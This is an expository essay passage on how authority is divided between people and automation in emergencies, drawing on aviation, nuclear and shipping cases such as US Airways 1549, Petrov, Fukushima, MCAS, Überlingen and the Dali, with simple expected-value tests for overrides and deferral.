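Stress may also strengthen habits. In a 2009 experiment by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, people learned which choices earned which foods, then ate their fill of one food. Unstressed people became less likely to make the choice that earned it, but people who had been stressed earlier, by holding a hand in ice water while someone watched, kept making that choice. Later experiments have not always found this effect.

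A 1962 American army study by Mitchell Berkun and colleagues came closer to producing the fear of dying than ice water does. The researchers made soldiers on a flight believe that the aircraft was about to ditch in the sea, and gave them emergency paperwork to complete. The frightened soldiers did worse on it than a comparison group. An ethics committee would probably not approve the experiment today.

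People may not recognise stress as a danger. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pilots downplay impact of stress on flight safety*, private pilots were more likely than not to choose to take off in scenarios where the pilot was stressed. They were less likely to take off if the pilot was ill or the airspeed indicator was faulty.

Frightened people may well try harder, but they also find it harder to switch to a different approach, and the argument for shared fate depends on their being able to switch.

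### Pressing on with the plan

People often carry on with a plan after conditions have made it unsafe, which researchers call plan continuation. The crew may fully understand the situation, unlike in cases of fixation on a wrong diagnosis. Changing the plan has a definite downside, such as a delay, while the danger of continuing is uncertain and often grows in small steps. As people get closer to finishing, they also feel they have less left to endure.

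In 1999 Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the flight paths of airliners arriving around Dallas with weather radar data. Pilots, whose own lives were at stake, were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm when they were close to the airport, running late, following another aircraft or flying after dark.

In June of that year, an American Airlines MD-82 landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. The captain had continued the approach although he had as much at stake as anyone on board, and he and ten passengers died. The crew had forgotten to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop. US investigators blamed the decision to continue the approach and the failure to check the spoilers, and also cited fatigue and the stress of trying to land in those conditions.

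The decision to fly AI2379 on to Delhi may also have been plan continuation, or it may have been reasonable given what the crew knew.

A planning program that compares every option afresh each second is not biased toward its earlier choice. But it will still continue toward landing in a thunderstorm if its objective doesn't penalize doing so.

### Giving up the aircraft: US Airways 1549

The opposite of pressing on is a sacrifice decision, in which someone gives up one goal to protect a more important one. These decisions are hard partly because the loss is certain and nobody may ever be able to prove it was necessary.

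On 15 January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. About a minute later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson River. He considered landing at Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but decided against it. Three and a half minutes after the bird strike he landed on the river, and all 155 people on board survived.

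Investigators later asked pilots to try to reach a runway in a simulator.

| Runway | When the pilot turned | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | At once | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | At once | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | At once | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Pilots who turned at once succeeded in eight of 15 attempts, but they knew in advance what would happen and what they were going to do about it. Their success rate therefore doesn't show that Sullenberger gave up a reasonable chance of saving the aircraft. The 35-second delay allowed for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide. One attempt with that delay is weak evidence of the exact odds, but an aircraft without thrust loses height throughout the delay and can't regain it. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

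Sullenberger later wrote that he had given up the goal of saving the aircraft in order to save lives. His choice is consistent with the idea that people look beyond the obvious options when their own lives are at stake, but it may simply show that an experienced pilot judged the glide correctly. A remote pilot with the same view, controls and skill might have made the same choice, but nobody has tested this.

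The investigators found that workload and stress contributed to the captain letting the speed fall below what he intended on the final approach, which made the impact harder. The A320's computers kept the wing from stalling by limiting how far he could raise the nose. The captain had chosen where to land, and the automation protected him from an error that people are prone to make under stress.

### What Petrov knew and what he wanted

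Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

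Petrov had several reasons to doubt the report. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. The system was new, and he knew it had flaws. Staff watching the satellite pictures could see no launches, and ground radar showed nothing, although missiles would not yet have been within its range. He also strongly wished not to be the man who started a nuclear war.

A simple formula separates the knowledge from the wish. If p is the probability that the attack is real, he should report it as real when

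p × (harm from dismissing a real attack) > (1 − p) × (harm from reporting a false one).

If a false report and a missed attack would do equal harm, he should report an attack when its probability is above 50%. If a false report would do nine times as much harm, the probability has to be above 90%. Had his evidence put the probability at 10%, he would not have reported an attack in either case, so his dread of starting a war would have made no difference.

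In interviews decades later, however, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50–50. If he believed that at the time, the evidence didn't settle the question, and what he wanted may have decided it. But the figure may not match what he thought that night, because he gave it long after he knew the outcome.

A program could use the same formula if someone decided in advance how much weight to give each of the two harms. Military planners in 1983 might have feared a missed attack more than a false report. So it matters whose values go into the formula, and that would be just as true with another officer on duty.

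### The order that Yoshida ignored

On the evening of 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, workers at Fukushima Daiichi began pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the fresh water had run out. Salt water would ruin the reactor, so this was a sacrifice decision too. The power company's representative at the prime minister's office then telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop. Officials in Tokyo were still discussing the plan, including whether seawater could restart the chain reaction.

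Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to keep going no matter what he heard next. Then he announced over the video link to Tokyo that the pumping would stop.

His choice may reflect shared fate, since he was on the site and the people instructing him were not. But he also knew more than they did about the reactor and was under less political pressure, and any of these differences could explain what he did. The practical benefit is also uncertain, because much of the fuel had already melted and later analyses suggest that a lot of the water leaked into other pipes before it reached the reactor.

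The deception also left headquarters misinformed about the state of the plant. People remember the case because Yoshida was right to keep cooling the reactor, but a manager who was equally determined and wrong could have deceived headquarters in the same way.

### When the motive is the danger

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The Airbus A320 hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that Lubitz had acted deliberately. He had hidden his mental illness from the airline, and the investigators thought he might have done so partly because he feared losing his right to fly, and with it his income.

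Sharing the aircraft's fate does not deter a pilot who wants to die. Joslin generally argues for giving remote pilots a sense of shared fate, but he accepts this exception. He suggests that disabling the cockpit controls and flying the aircraft from the ground might have prevented the crash.

Such cases show that the argument for relying on a person who has something at stake depends on that person's motive, which a designer can't check. They are extremely rare, so they aren't evidence that human motives usually make flying more dangerous.

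### A written objective in place of a motive

On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot was set to descend to a particular altitude. A separate system warned of the terrain, but it was not connected to the autopilot, which kept descending.

An objective is usually a quantity that the machine tries to make as large or as small as possible, together with limits it must respect. A route planner might minimise

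cost = a × delay + b × fuel used + c × risk of damage,

where a, b and c are weights that the designers choose. Anything missing from the formula has a weight of zero. If it does not mention people on the ground, the planner will accept any danger to them in exchange for a minute less delay. The designers may care a great deal about those people, but the machine has only the formula.

The machine can also choose only among the options that it can represent. For illustration, suppose an airliner has lost its engines over a city. A glide to the runway has a 50% chance of success, and only 5% of the people on board would survive a failed attempt. Expected survival is then

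0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%.

Landing on the river destroys the aircraft, but 85% of the people on board are expected to survive.

| Objective | Options in the program | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Save the aircraft | Runway, river | Runway |
| Save as many people on board as possible | Runway only | Runway |
| Save as many people on board as possible | Runway, river | River |

In the first row, the designers wrote the wrong objective. In the second, they wrote the right one but did not think of rivers, so giving human life more weight in the formula would not have helped.

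A broad objective such as "save as many people as possible" covers more situations than "hold this altitude", but it requires the machine to predict how many people each action would save, and those predictions are least reliable in a situation nobody has modelled. A narrow objective is easy to calculate and test, but it doesn't cover cases its designers did not imagine. Longo describes a standard under which a system must respond to the reasons that make its mission legitimate as well as carry out a technical objective. That is a good description of what people want from automation in a novel emergency, but it doesn't include a method for writing those reasons down.

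Persistence, at least, does not need a motive. The planning agents described earlier kept proposing commands to a simulator until it accepted one or time ran out, without becoming tired or discouraged. People have an advantage when they can add an option to the list, such as the river. That advantage comes from what they know about the world, and nobody has shown that it comes from fear.

A machine's inability to panic helps most when it has the right objective, sound information and a suitable option, and the hard part is carrying that option out under pressure, as when keeping a wing from stalling. It helps little when the machine's assessment of the situation is wrong. In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five missiles that did not exist. The benefit also ends when an autopilot disengages, because a person who can panic must then handle the rest of the emergency.

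### Which effects are shown

| Claim | Standing | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Fear narrows attention and weakens working memory | Shown, mostly with mild stress in laboratories | Measurements of stress during real emergencies |
| People press on with a plan as they near its end | Shown in flight records, with several possible causes | Simulator trials that vary one pressure at a time |
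| Motion cues change how people control a remote aircraft | Shown in small experiments, but the direction depends on the task | Larger trials with experienced remote pilots |
| People decide better when their own lives are at stake | Plausible, but untested | On-board and remote crews with the same displays, delay and training |
| Conscience leads people to options outside the rules | Plausible, from famous cases that mostly ended well | A collection of cases that includes people who broke the rules and were wrong |
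| Machines decide better because they don't panic | Plausible where the objective and options fit the emergency | Trials using faults that the designers left out |

There is no good evidence for putting a person on board just so that they will fear crashing. It would be more useful to agree in advance which goals may be given up in an emergency, and in what order, and to have both the people and the automation use that ranking. Sullenberger could give up a valuable aircraft without asking anyone, but Yoshida had to pretend to obey orders to keep cooling a reactor.

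## Deciding who has the last word

If a pilot pulls a plane's nose up while software pushes it down, whichever prevails has authority, or the last word. Designers have to assign authority in advance, because nobody can negotiate it in the few seconds such a conflict may last.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing happens | A diagnostic aid suggests a leaking valve |
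| Consent | Nothing happens | Software prepares to close the valve and waits for approval |
| Veto | The machine acts when time runs out | A car will pull over in ten seconds unless the driver objects |
| Automatic action that a person can cancel | The machine acts at once | A car brakes by itself, but the driver can override it |
| Automatic action that nobody can cancel | The machine acts at once | Control rods drop into a reactor |

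If a person is asleep, absent or too confused to respond, a system that needs their consent will not act, but one that gives them only a veto will. The designer therefore has to decide whether wrongly acting or wrongly waiting would do more harm. People also need enough time to use a veto. Many drivers take longer than 2.7 seconds to respond to a takeover request, so a three-second veto window is close to automatic action, except that someone may later blame the driver for not objecting.

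For crises nobody expected, Sharma and Pursiainen add an arrangement in which people are "in command". People set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which a decision must go to a higher level, and the AI acts only within those bounds. This gives people the last word over the rules without requiring them to approve every action. But people set these rules before the emergency, based on the events they could imagine, so somebody must also be able to change the rules during it.

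### The Fitts list

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the time.

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with smooth and precise force |
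| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to general conclusions | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

De Winter and Dodou (2011) report in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list is still in use. They defend it as a simple theory that gets the main pattern right: it makes sense to automate a task when the machine does it better.

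Its best-known critics, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, object that automating a task changes more than who performs it. For example, an autopilot that holds a heading better than a pilot also leaves the pilot out of practice. The criticism is fair, but a designer still has to decide whether to install the autopilot.

In a novel emergency, a more important objection is that the list ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge critics have pointed out. Diagnosing a fault that neither recognises is such a task. The list would assign it to people because it calls for improvisation, but people could be better at it than a 1951 machine and still do it badly. Fitts and his co-authors knew that the comparison would become outdated, and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

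### Ten levels of automation

Engineers later replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the most familiar version, which has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
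| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The usual objection to the scale is that it describes how to divide work between people and computers but barely covers how they can cooperate. It also leaves authority unclear at levels 7 to 9, which specify what the computer tells the person after acting but not whether the person can cancel the action. Two systems at level 7 could therefore differ in who has the last word.

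A single automation rating can also hide differences within one machine. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed rating perception, analysis, decision and action separately. For example, a plant's software might gather and sort readings without help, while the operator makes every decision. A designer who uses the scale this way should also record who can cancel each automatic action, by what means, and how quickly.

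### Does uncertainty favour people?

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, proposed a rule for choosing between people and machines. She started with Rasmussen's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour and added expertise, which she thinks people gain only by using their knowledge in very different conditions. Skills are the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rules are possible candidates if they are well tested. As uncertainty rises, the work depends more on knowledge and expertise, so Cummings gives people the leading role, with computers helping them search and filter information.

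Her main reason is that an algorithm uses only the variables its designers thought important. She gives US Airways 1549 as a case in which the captain and the flight computers worked well together. She also cites an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots in a search task. Letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50% over leaving it alone. However, the task did not involve a fault that nobody understood.

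The main objection is that uncertainty makes people perform worse too. Half the Halden crews missed their time limit when a second fault masked a familiar one. Cummings herself says the Air France 447 pilots could not cope with uncertainty because they lacked the right knowledge or expertise. If she is right, the rule favours experts, and there may be none on duty. Reliable automation produces many pilots with thousands of trouble-free hours, and by her definition they are less expert than pilots who have handled many failures.

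#### What machine reasoning changes

Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning was "for now" beyond computers. That is no longer true, because the language-model agents described earlier can do some of it. But they did badly on the hardest cases, and nobody has deliberately tested them on new types of fault.

These results weaken the reason for her rule, but they don't establish the opposite rule, because a system can reason well from the available evidence and still lack the evidence it needs. A better reasoner might notice sooner that three airspeed readings disagree, but it could not see ice in a probe if no sensor detected it. On Qantas 32, a pilot supplied the missing evidence by going to look.

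An agent that needs tens of seconds for each decision can't have the last word in an emergency that lasts four seconds. The automatic systems that act fast enough mostly use simple fixed logic, so progress in language models does little to make them more trustworthy.

A better version of the rule would give more authority to whoever has independent evidence and enough time to use it. In a slow emergency that could be a person, a machine or both. In a fast one, the designer has to decide beforehand whether the machine should act.

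### A test for an override

An override is an automatic action that replaces what the person is doing. It helps when the danger is real and can do harm when it isn't. Let q be the share of activations that are genuine. By the same weighing of harms as in Petrov's case, the override pays if

q × (loss it prevents) > (1 − q) × (loss it causes).

Sheridan and Parasuraman published a similar expected-value analysis in 2000. The numbers below are illustrative. They measure loss as the change in the probability of destroying an aircraft, so an override that cuts that probability from 50% to 5% prevents a loss of 0.45.

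| | Override A | Override B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activations that are genuine, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss prevented by a genuine activation | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Loss caused by a false activation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Average prevented per activation | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 |
| Average caused per activation | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Net effect of 100 activations | About 40 aircraft saved | About 40 aircraft lost |

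Both overrides are equally good at dealing with the danger they were built for, so a demonstration of that danger would not distinguish them.

As with the plant monitor's alarms, q can be low even when the sensor is good. If a danger arises once in 10 million flights and the sensor gives a false reading once in a million flights, q is 1/11, or about 9%.

The override breaks even when

q = loss caused / (loss prevented + loss caused).

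That is 2.2% for A and 52.6% for B. The difference matters in a novel emergency because designers estimate q from the faults they know about, and an unlisted fault may trigger the override in ways they never considered. Override A would still be worth having if q turned out to be 5% instead of 90%. Making false activations nearly harmless protects against surprises better than estimating that they will be rare.

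#### Whether to allow a person to cancel

The same method helps decide whether an override should have a cancel button. Suppose crews cancel 90% of false activations in time to prevent any harm, but also cancel 20% of genuine ones.

| Net benefit per activation | Override A | Override B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can cancel | +0.404 | −0.405 |
| The crew can cancel | +0.324 | −0.009 |

The cancel button reduces override A's benefit by a fifth. It removes nearly all the harm from override B, though B is still slightly worse than having no override. So the case for a cancel button is strongest when false activations are common and dangerous. But this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of crews cancel in time, which would need to be tested on crews who don't know what is coming.

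### When automatic action helped

The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to F-16 fighters in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When only about a second and a half remains to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. On a training flight in 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a tight turn and the aircraft dived. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before he had fully recovered. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit the system with saving at least a dozen pilots.

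Acting so late makes q high, since a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so already. A false activation usually does little harm, because it sends the aircraft away from the ground. The system doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so it can work when the reason for the dive is new. It does need an accurate position, a correct map and an aircraft that still responds to its controls. The pilot can override it. The published count of saves is encouraging, but estimating q would also require a count of the false activations.

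Garmin's automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the aircraft's operator, the system engaged automatically, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on. It picked an airport near Denver, flew there and landed.

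The system also wrongly announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The danger was still real, because thin air at altitude can confuse pilots without their noticing. The mistake did little harm because landing was sensible whether or not the pilots could fly, and because they could have cancelled the landing. One landing can't show how often the system would choose badly.

Automation can also help without overriding anyone. On 17 February 2024, the captain of Lufthansa flight 1140, an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board, left the cockpit. The first officer then had a seizure and lost consciousness. For about ten minutes nobody was in control, but the autopilot held the aircraft on its course, even though the unconscious pilot had apparently touched some of the controls. The captain could not get in with the normal door code, so he entered the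 emergency code. The first officer recovered enough to open the door before that code took effect, and the captain diverted to Madrid.

The autopilot allowed ten minutes in which a person could return, but if nobody had, it could not have chosen an airport and landed there by itself.

### When automatic action did harm

MCAS, the software that pushed the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down, shows how an override can fail the test. Boeing designed it for a rare condition, flight at an unusually steep angle to the airflow, but it relied on one sensor at a time to detect that condition. False readings activated it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

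The pilots could cut off electrical power to the motor that MCAS used, so in principle they had the last word. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and disagreeing instruments, and nobody had told the Indonesian pilots that MCAS existed.

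In the test's terms, Boeing treated the loss from a false activation as small because it expected pilots to cancel the activation. Three crews are known to have met the fault. Only one, which flew the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, switched off the motor and landed safely. Three flights are too few for a reliable rate, but two losses in three are much closer to override B than to override A.

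Boeing's redesign should raise q, because the software now compares two sensors. It also reduces the harm from a false activation, because the software activates only once for each event and its movement is small enough for a pilot to overcome by pulling back.

A less clear case involved a JetBlue Airbus A320 that pitched down without a command on 30 October 2025 while flying from Cancún to Newark. It diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people needed hospital treatment. Airbus attributed the event to corrupted data in a flight-control computer and said intense solar radiation might have corrupted the data. Airlines then had to change software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft.

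This was a malfunction in the computer that moves the control surfaces, not a deliberate override, so q doesn't apply directly. But on a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the surfaces even when the pilot is flying by hand, so authority over the autopilot isn't authority over every computer. The repair also shows how many aircraft a shared weakness can affect, because thousands used the same software.

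### Two instructions and no clear rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching the same point over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

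A rule that crews always obey TCAS would have prevented the collision, because TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. A rule that they always ignore it would also have worked, since the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know which instructions the system had given the crews. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in a similar conflict in January 2001, but the international rules had not yet changed. Since 2003 the rules have clearly required pilots to follow the system's avoidance instruction even if a controller says otherwise.

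TCAS here gives advice that the pilot must follow, an arrangement that the ten-level scale doesn't describe well. It gets priority because it updates faster than the controller's radar did and coordinates directly with the other aircraft. A source that is wrong slightly more often can still be the better choice if everyone follows it.

### The Dali

Whether people or automation have authority can also depend on how a switch is set. At about 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. About four minutes later it hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers.

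A misplaced label kept a wire from fitting securely into its connection, according to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). The poor connection opened a breaker and cut the low-voltage supply, so the ship lost its lighting, its steering pumps and the pump that sent cooling water to the main engine.

A second transformer could have restored power, but the breakers were in manual mode, so the crew had to switch to it themselves. The blackout lasted 58 seconds and would have lasted ten in automatic mode, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finding Loose Wire in Dali's Switchboard Took a Month*. At roughly nine knots, the ship travelled about 220 metres in the extra 48 seconds. By the test above, automatic switching looks like a good choice, because using the second transformer unnecessarily should do little harm.

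The ship's other settings are a reason to doubt that everything should have been automatic. When the cooling-water pump stopped, a safety system shut down the main engine to keep it from overheating, as the rules for ships of its class required. The shutdown left the ship without propulsion near a bridge. A system that took the whole ship's situation into account might have kept the engine running, even if that damaged it.

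Ten-second switching would probably not have prevented the second blackout either. The crew had been supplying fuel to the generators with a flushing pump that did not restart by itself. Someone had to go down two decks in the dark to restart it, according to AP's *NTSB finds 2 blackouts struck huge cargo ship*. Automating one step can't restore a system quickly if a later step requires someone to walk to the equipment.

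The crew's reactions don't seem to have been the problem. Good Morning America reports that the NTSB found their response to the first blackout timely. The shipbuilder blames the manual mode and the use of the flushing pump in a statement carried by The Waterways Journal, but it has an interest in who is blamed. The NTSB also criticises both practices but says neither caused the first blackout.

### Hard and soft limits

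Aircraft designers disagree about whether a pilot should ever be able to exceed the limits of normal flight. Airbus mostly uses hard limits. In its normal control mode, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or stalling the wing, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners mostly use soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

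A hard limit is useful when somebody has to react violently without thinking. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will get nearly the most lift available without stalling. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot has to judge how hard to pull. A hard limit also helped US Airways 1549.

A soft limit is useful when damaging the aircraft is better than losing it. In the 1985 China Airlines dive described earlier, the Boeing 747 withstood about twice the load its designers allowed for in normal flight. Parts of the tail came off, but the crew regained control. That aircraft had no electronic limits, so the case doesn't prove that a hard limit would have been fatal, though it is a reason to let pilots exceed the normal load in an extreme emergency.

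Hard limits also depend on correct data. In October 2008, false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow made the computers on a Qantas A330 push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft was not close to a stall, and at first it did not respond when the captain pulled back on the sidestick.

Airbus reduces this risk by switching to alternate law when the computers detect that their sensors disagree, as happened on flight 447. But the pilot then loses stall protection when the instruments are least reliable. A soft limit avoids this sudden change but doesn't prevent a confused pilot from overriding it. Some accidents support each design, but accidents are a poor sample for choosing between them because most cases in which a protection works are never reported in the news.

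### Sharing the controls

Blended control adds the person's command to the machine's, so neither has complete authority. If the pilot moves the elevator control by four units and the automation adds one, the aircraft receives five. It is hard to decide how much the automation should be allowed to add when it could be faulty.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, prove a safety property for one such design. A filter repeatedly calculates the amount of help within set limits that is closest to what the automation proposes. Zero help always satisfies the limits, so the filter can always find an allowed amount, even if that means disengaging.

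An earlier version calculated the limits from the aircraft's actual flight. Faulty automation that pushed the aircraft off course therefore shifted the limits too, and the filter kept accepting the fault. The new version takes the limits from a second model in which the pilot flies alone, so faulty automation can't shift them.

They simulated an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing nose angle. The table shows the change in average tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone.

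| Automation's help | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting further and further off | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed, so that it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Multiplied by 35 | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from the faults, and its price was more than half of the benefit when the automation worked properly.

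The "pilot" in the simulator was an equation, not a person. The proof assumes that this pilot can control the aircraft steadily without help and that the model of the aircraft is correct. It guarantees that the pilot's workload stays within the limits and that the flight stays close to what the pilot would have achieved alone. That would have been valuable protection against something like MCAS. It would not have helped the unconscious F-16 student, whose unaided flight would have ended in a crash. Damage that changes how the aircraft responds would also make the comparison with unaided flight wrong.

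In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) run a psychological simulation of a driver and reduce it to a small set of states and responses. They then model driving as a game between the driver and the automation, and use a program to search for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If no such strategy exists, the designer learns before building anything that the automation needs more powers or better information about the driver.

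The guarantee holds only if the real driver behaves like the model, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something else in an emergency. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and refining the model when a strategy fails, but they had not yet applied that step in their driving example. Both methods can rule out certain failures of shared control, but only if someone has modelled the person and the machine correctly.

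### Flying with fewer pilots

Removing one of two pilots also removes someone who might disagree with the other. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps, and perhaps eventually having only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

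EASA's single-pilot research concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the risks the study could not adequately reduce included an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. The study did not show that single-pilot operations are dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well systems for helping a returning pilot catch up would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details.

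A sleeping pilot creates a particular problem of authority, which Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using two simulator experiments. People can think poorly for a while after waking, and earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for this to pass. The experiment on waking found no measurable effect on crew performance, but it had few participants, so it is weak evidence that the effect is harmless. Crews did report difficulty working together again after an unplanned awakening.

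Most participants in the other experiment also found it hard to wait out the required recovery period. Several called a fixed period artificial, and waiting seemed especially unrealistic when the pilot who had been asleep was the captain. The captain has the legal authority to decide, but may be the less capable pilot for the first half-hour after waking. A clear procedure would have to specify whether the pilot who stayed awake can refuse the captain's orders during that time.

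The other danger is that a lone pilot loses consciousness, as happened on the Lufthansa flight. Its captain had only stepped out of the cockpit, yet he needed several minutes to get back in. If the second pilot is asleep, something must first detect the problem and wake them. EASA wants systems that monitor pilots' health and workload before it reconsiders its position, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever manage the added risks well enough, though its members' jobs are partly at stake.

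Many designs for single-pilot aircraft rely on help from the ground. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed this research in *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* and found no settled rules for passing authority between the pilot, the aircraft and a ground operator. If the pilot collapses, control could go to the ground automatically or stay with the aircraft's own systems, and the ground operator needs a way to know which has happened. They also raise the rare possibility that the people in the air and on the ground are both hostile or suicidal, and ask whether a second ground operator should stand by. Designers can't dismiss that question after Germanwings, but every extra person who is able to take control could also do so by mistake.

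## When automation stops and asks for help

A ground operator who replaces a collapsed pilot takes over a whole flight, but most remote help is much more limited. For example, a driverless car that can't interpret something it encounters stops and sends a question to a person at a desk, who looks at the camera images and answers. This is deferral, in which an automated system stops and asks a person instead of acting alone.

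Deferral seems well suited to novel emergencies, because the machine only has to detect its own uncertainty, not diagnose the problem. But someone has to be free to respond and able to judge the situation better than the machine can.

### When asking is worth the wait

Let p be the chance that the machine makes a mistake if it acts alone, C the cost of that mistake, w the cost of each minute of waiting and t the number of minutes until an answer comes. If the person always answers correctly, the machine should ask when

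p × C > w × t.

Suppose a mistake costs 1,000 and waiting costs 1 a minute.

| Time until the answer | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) |
| 2 minutes | 0.002 (1 in 500) |
| 10 minutes | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

A car with a 1 in 250 chance of misjudging a junction should therefore ask for help if the answer takes 30 seconds, and drive on if it takes ten minutes. On ordinary days the wait hardly varies, so designers can set one fixed threshold for asking. In a regional emergency, many cars run into the same problem at once and the wait grows. Cars that keep the old threshold then ask for help when it isn't worth the delay, and each request lengthens the queue for the others.

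The formula should also account for helpers' mistakes. If helpers are wrong once in 1,000 answers, the 30-second threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015. The formula should also include the delay to people stuck behind the car. If ten of them each lose as much per minute as the passenger does, the original threshold of 0.0005 rises to 0.0055. A company that counts only its own passenger's time will design cars that ask for help too often.

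In a novel emergency, p is the least reliable number because the machine has to estimate it. A classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane a dog will not ask for help. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and ended up in a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. It issued a software update, but another of its cars later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). If the cars did not recognise the danger, more helpers would not have prevented these incidents.

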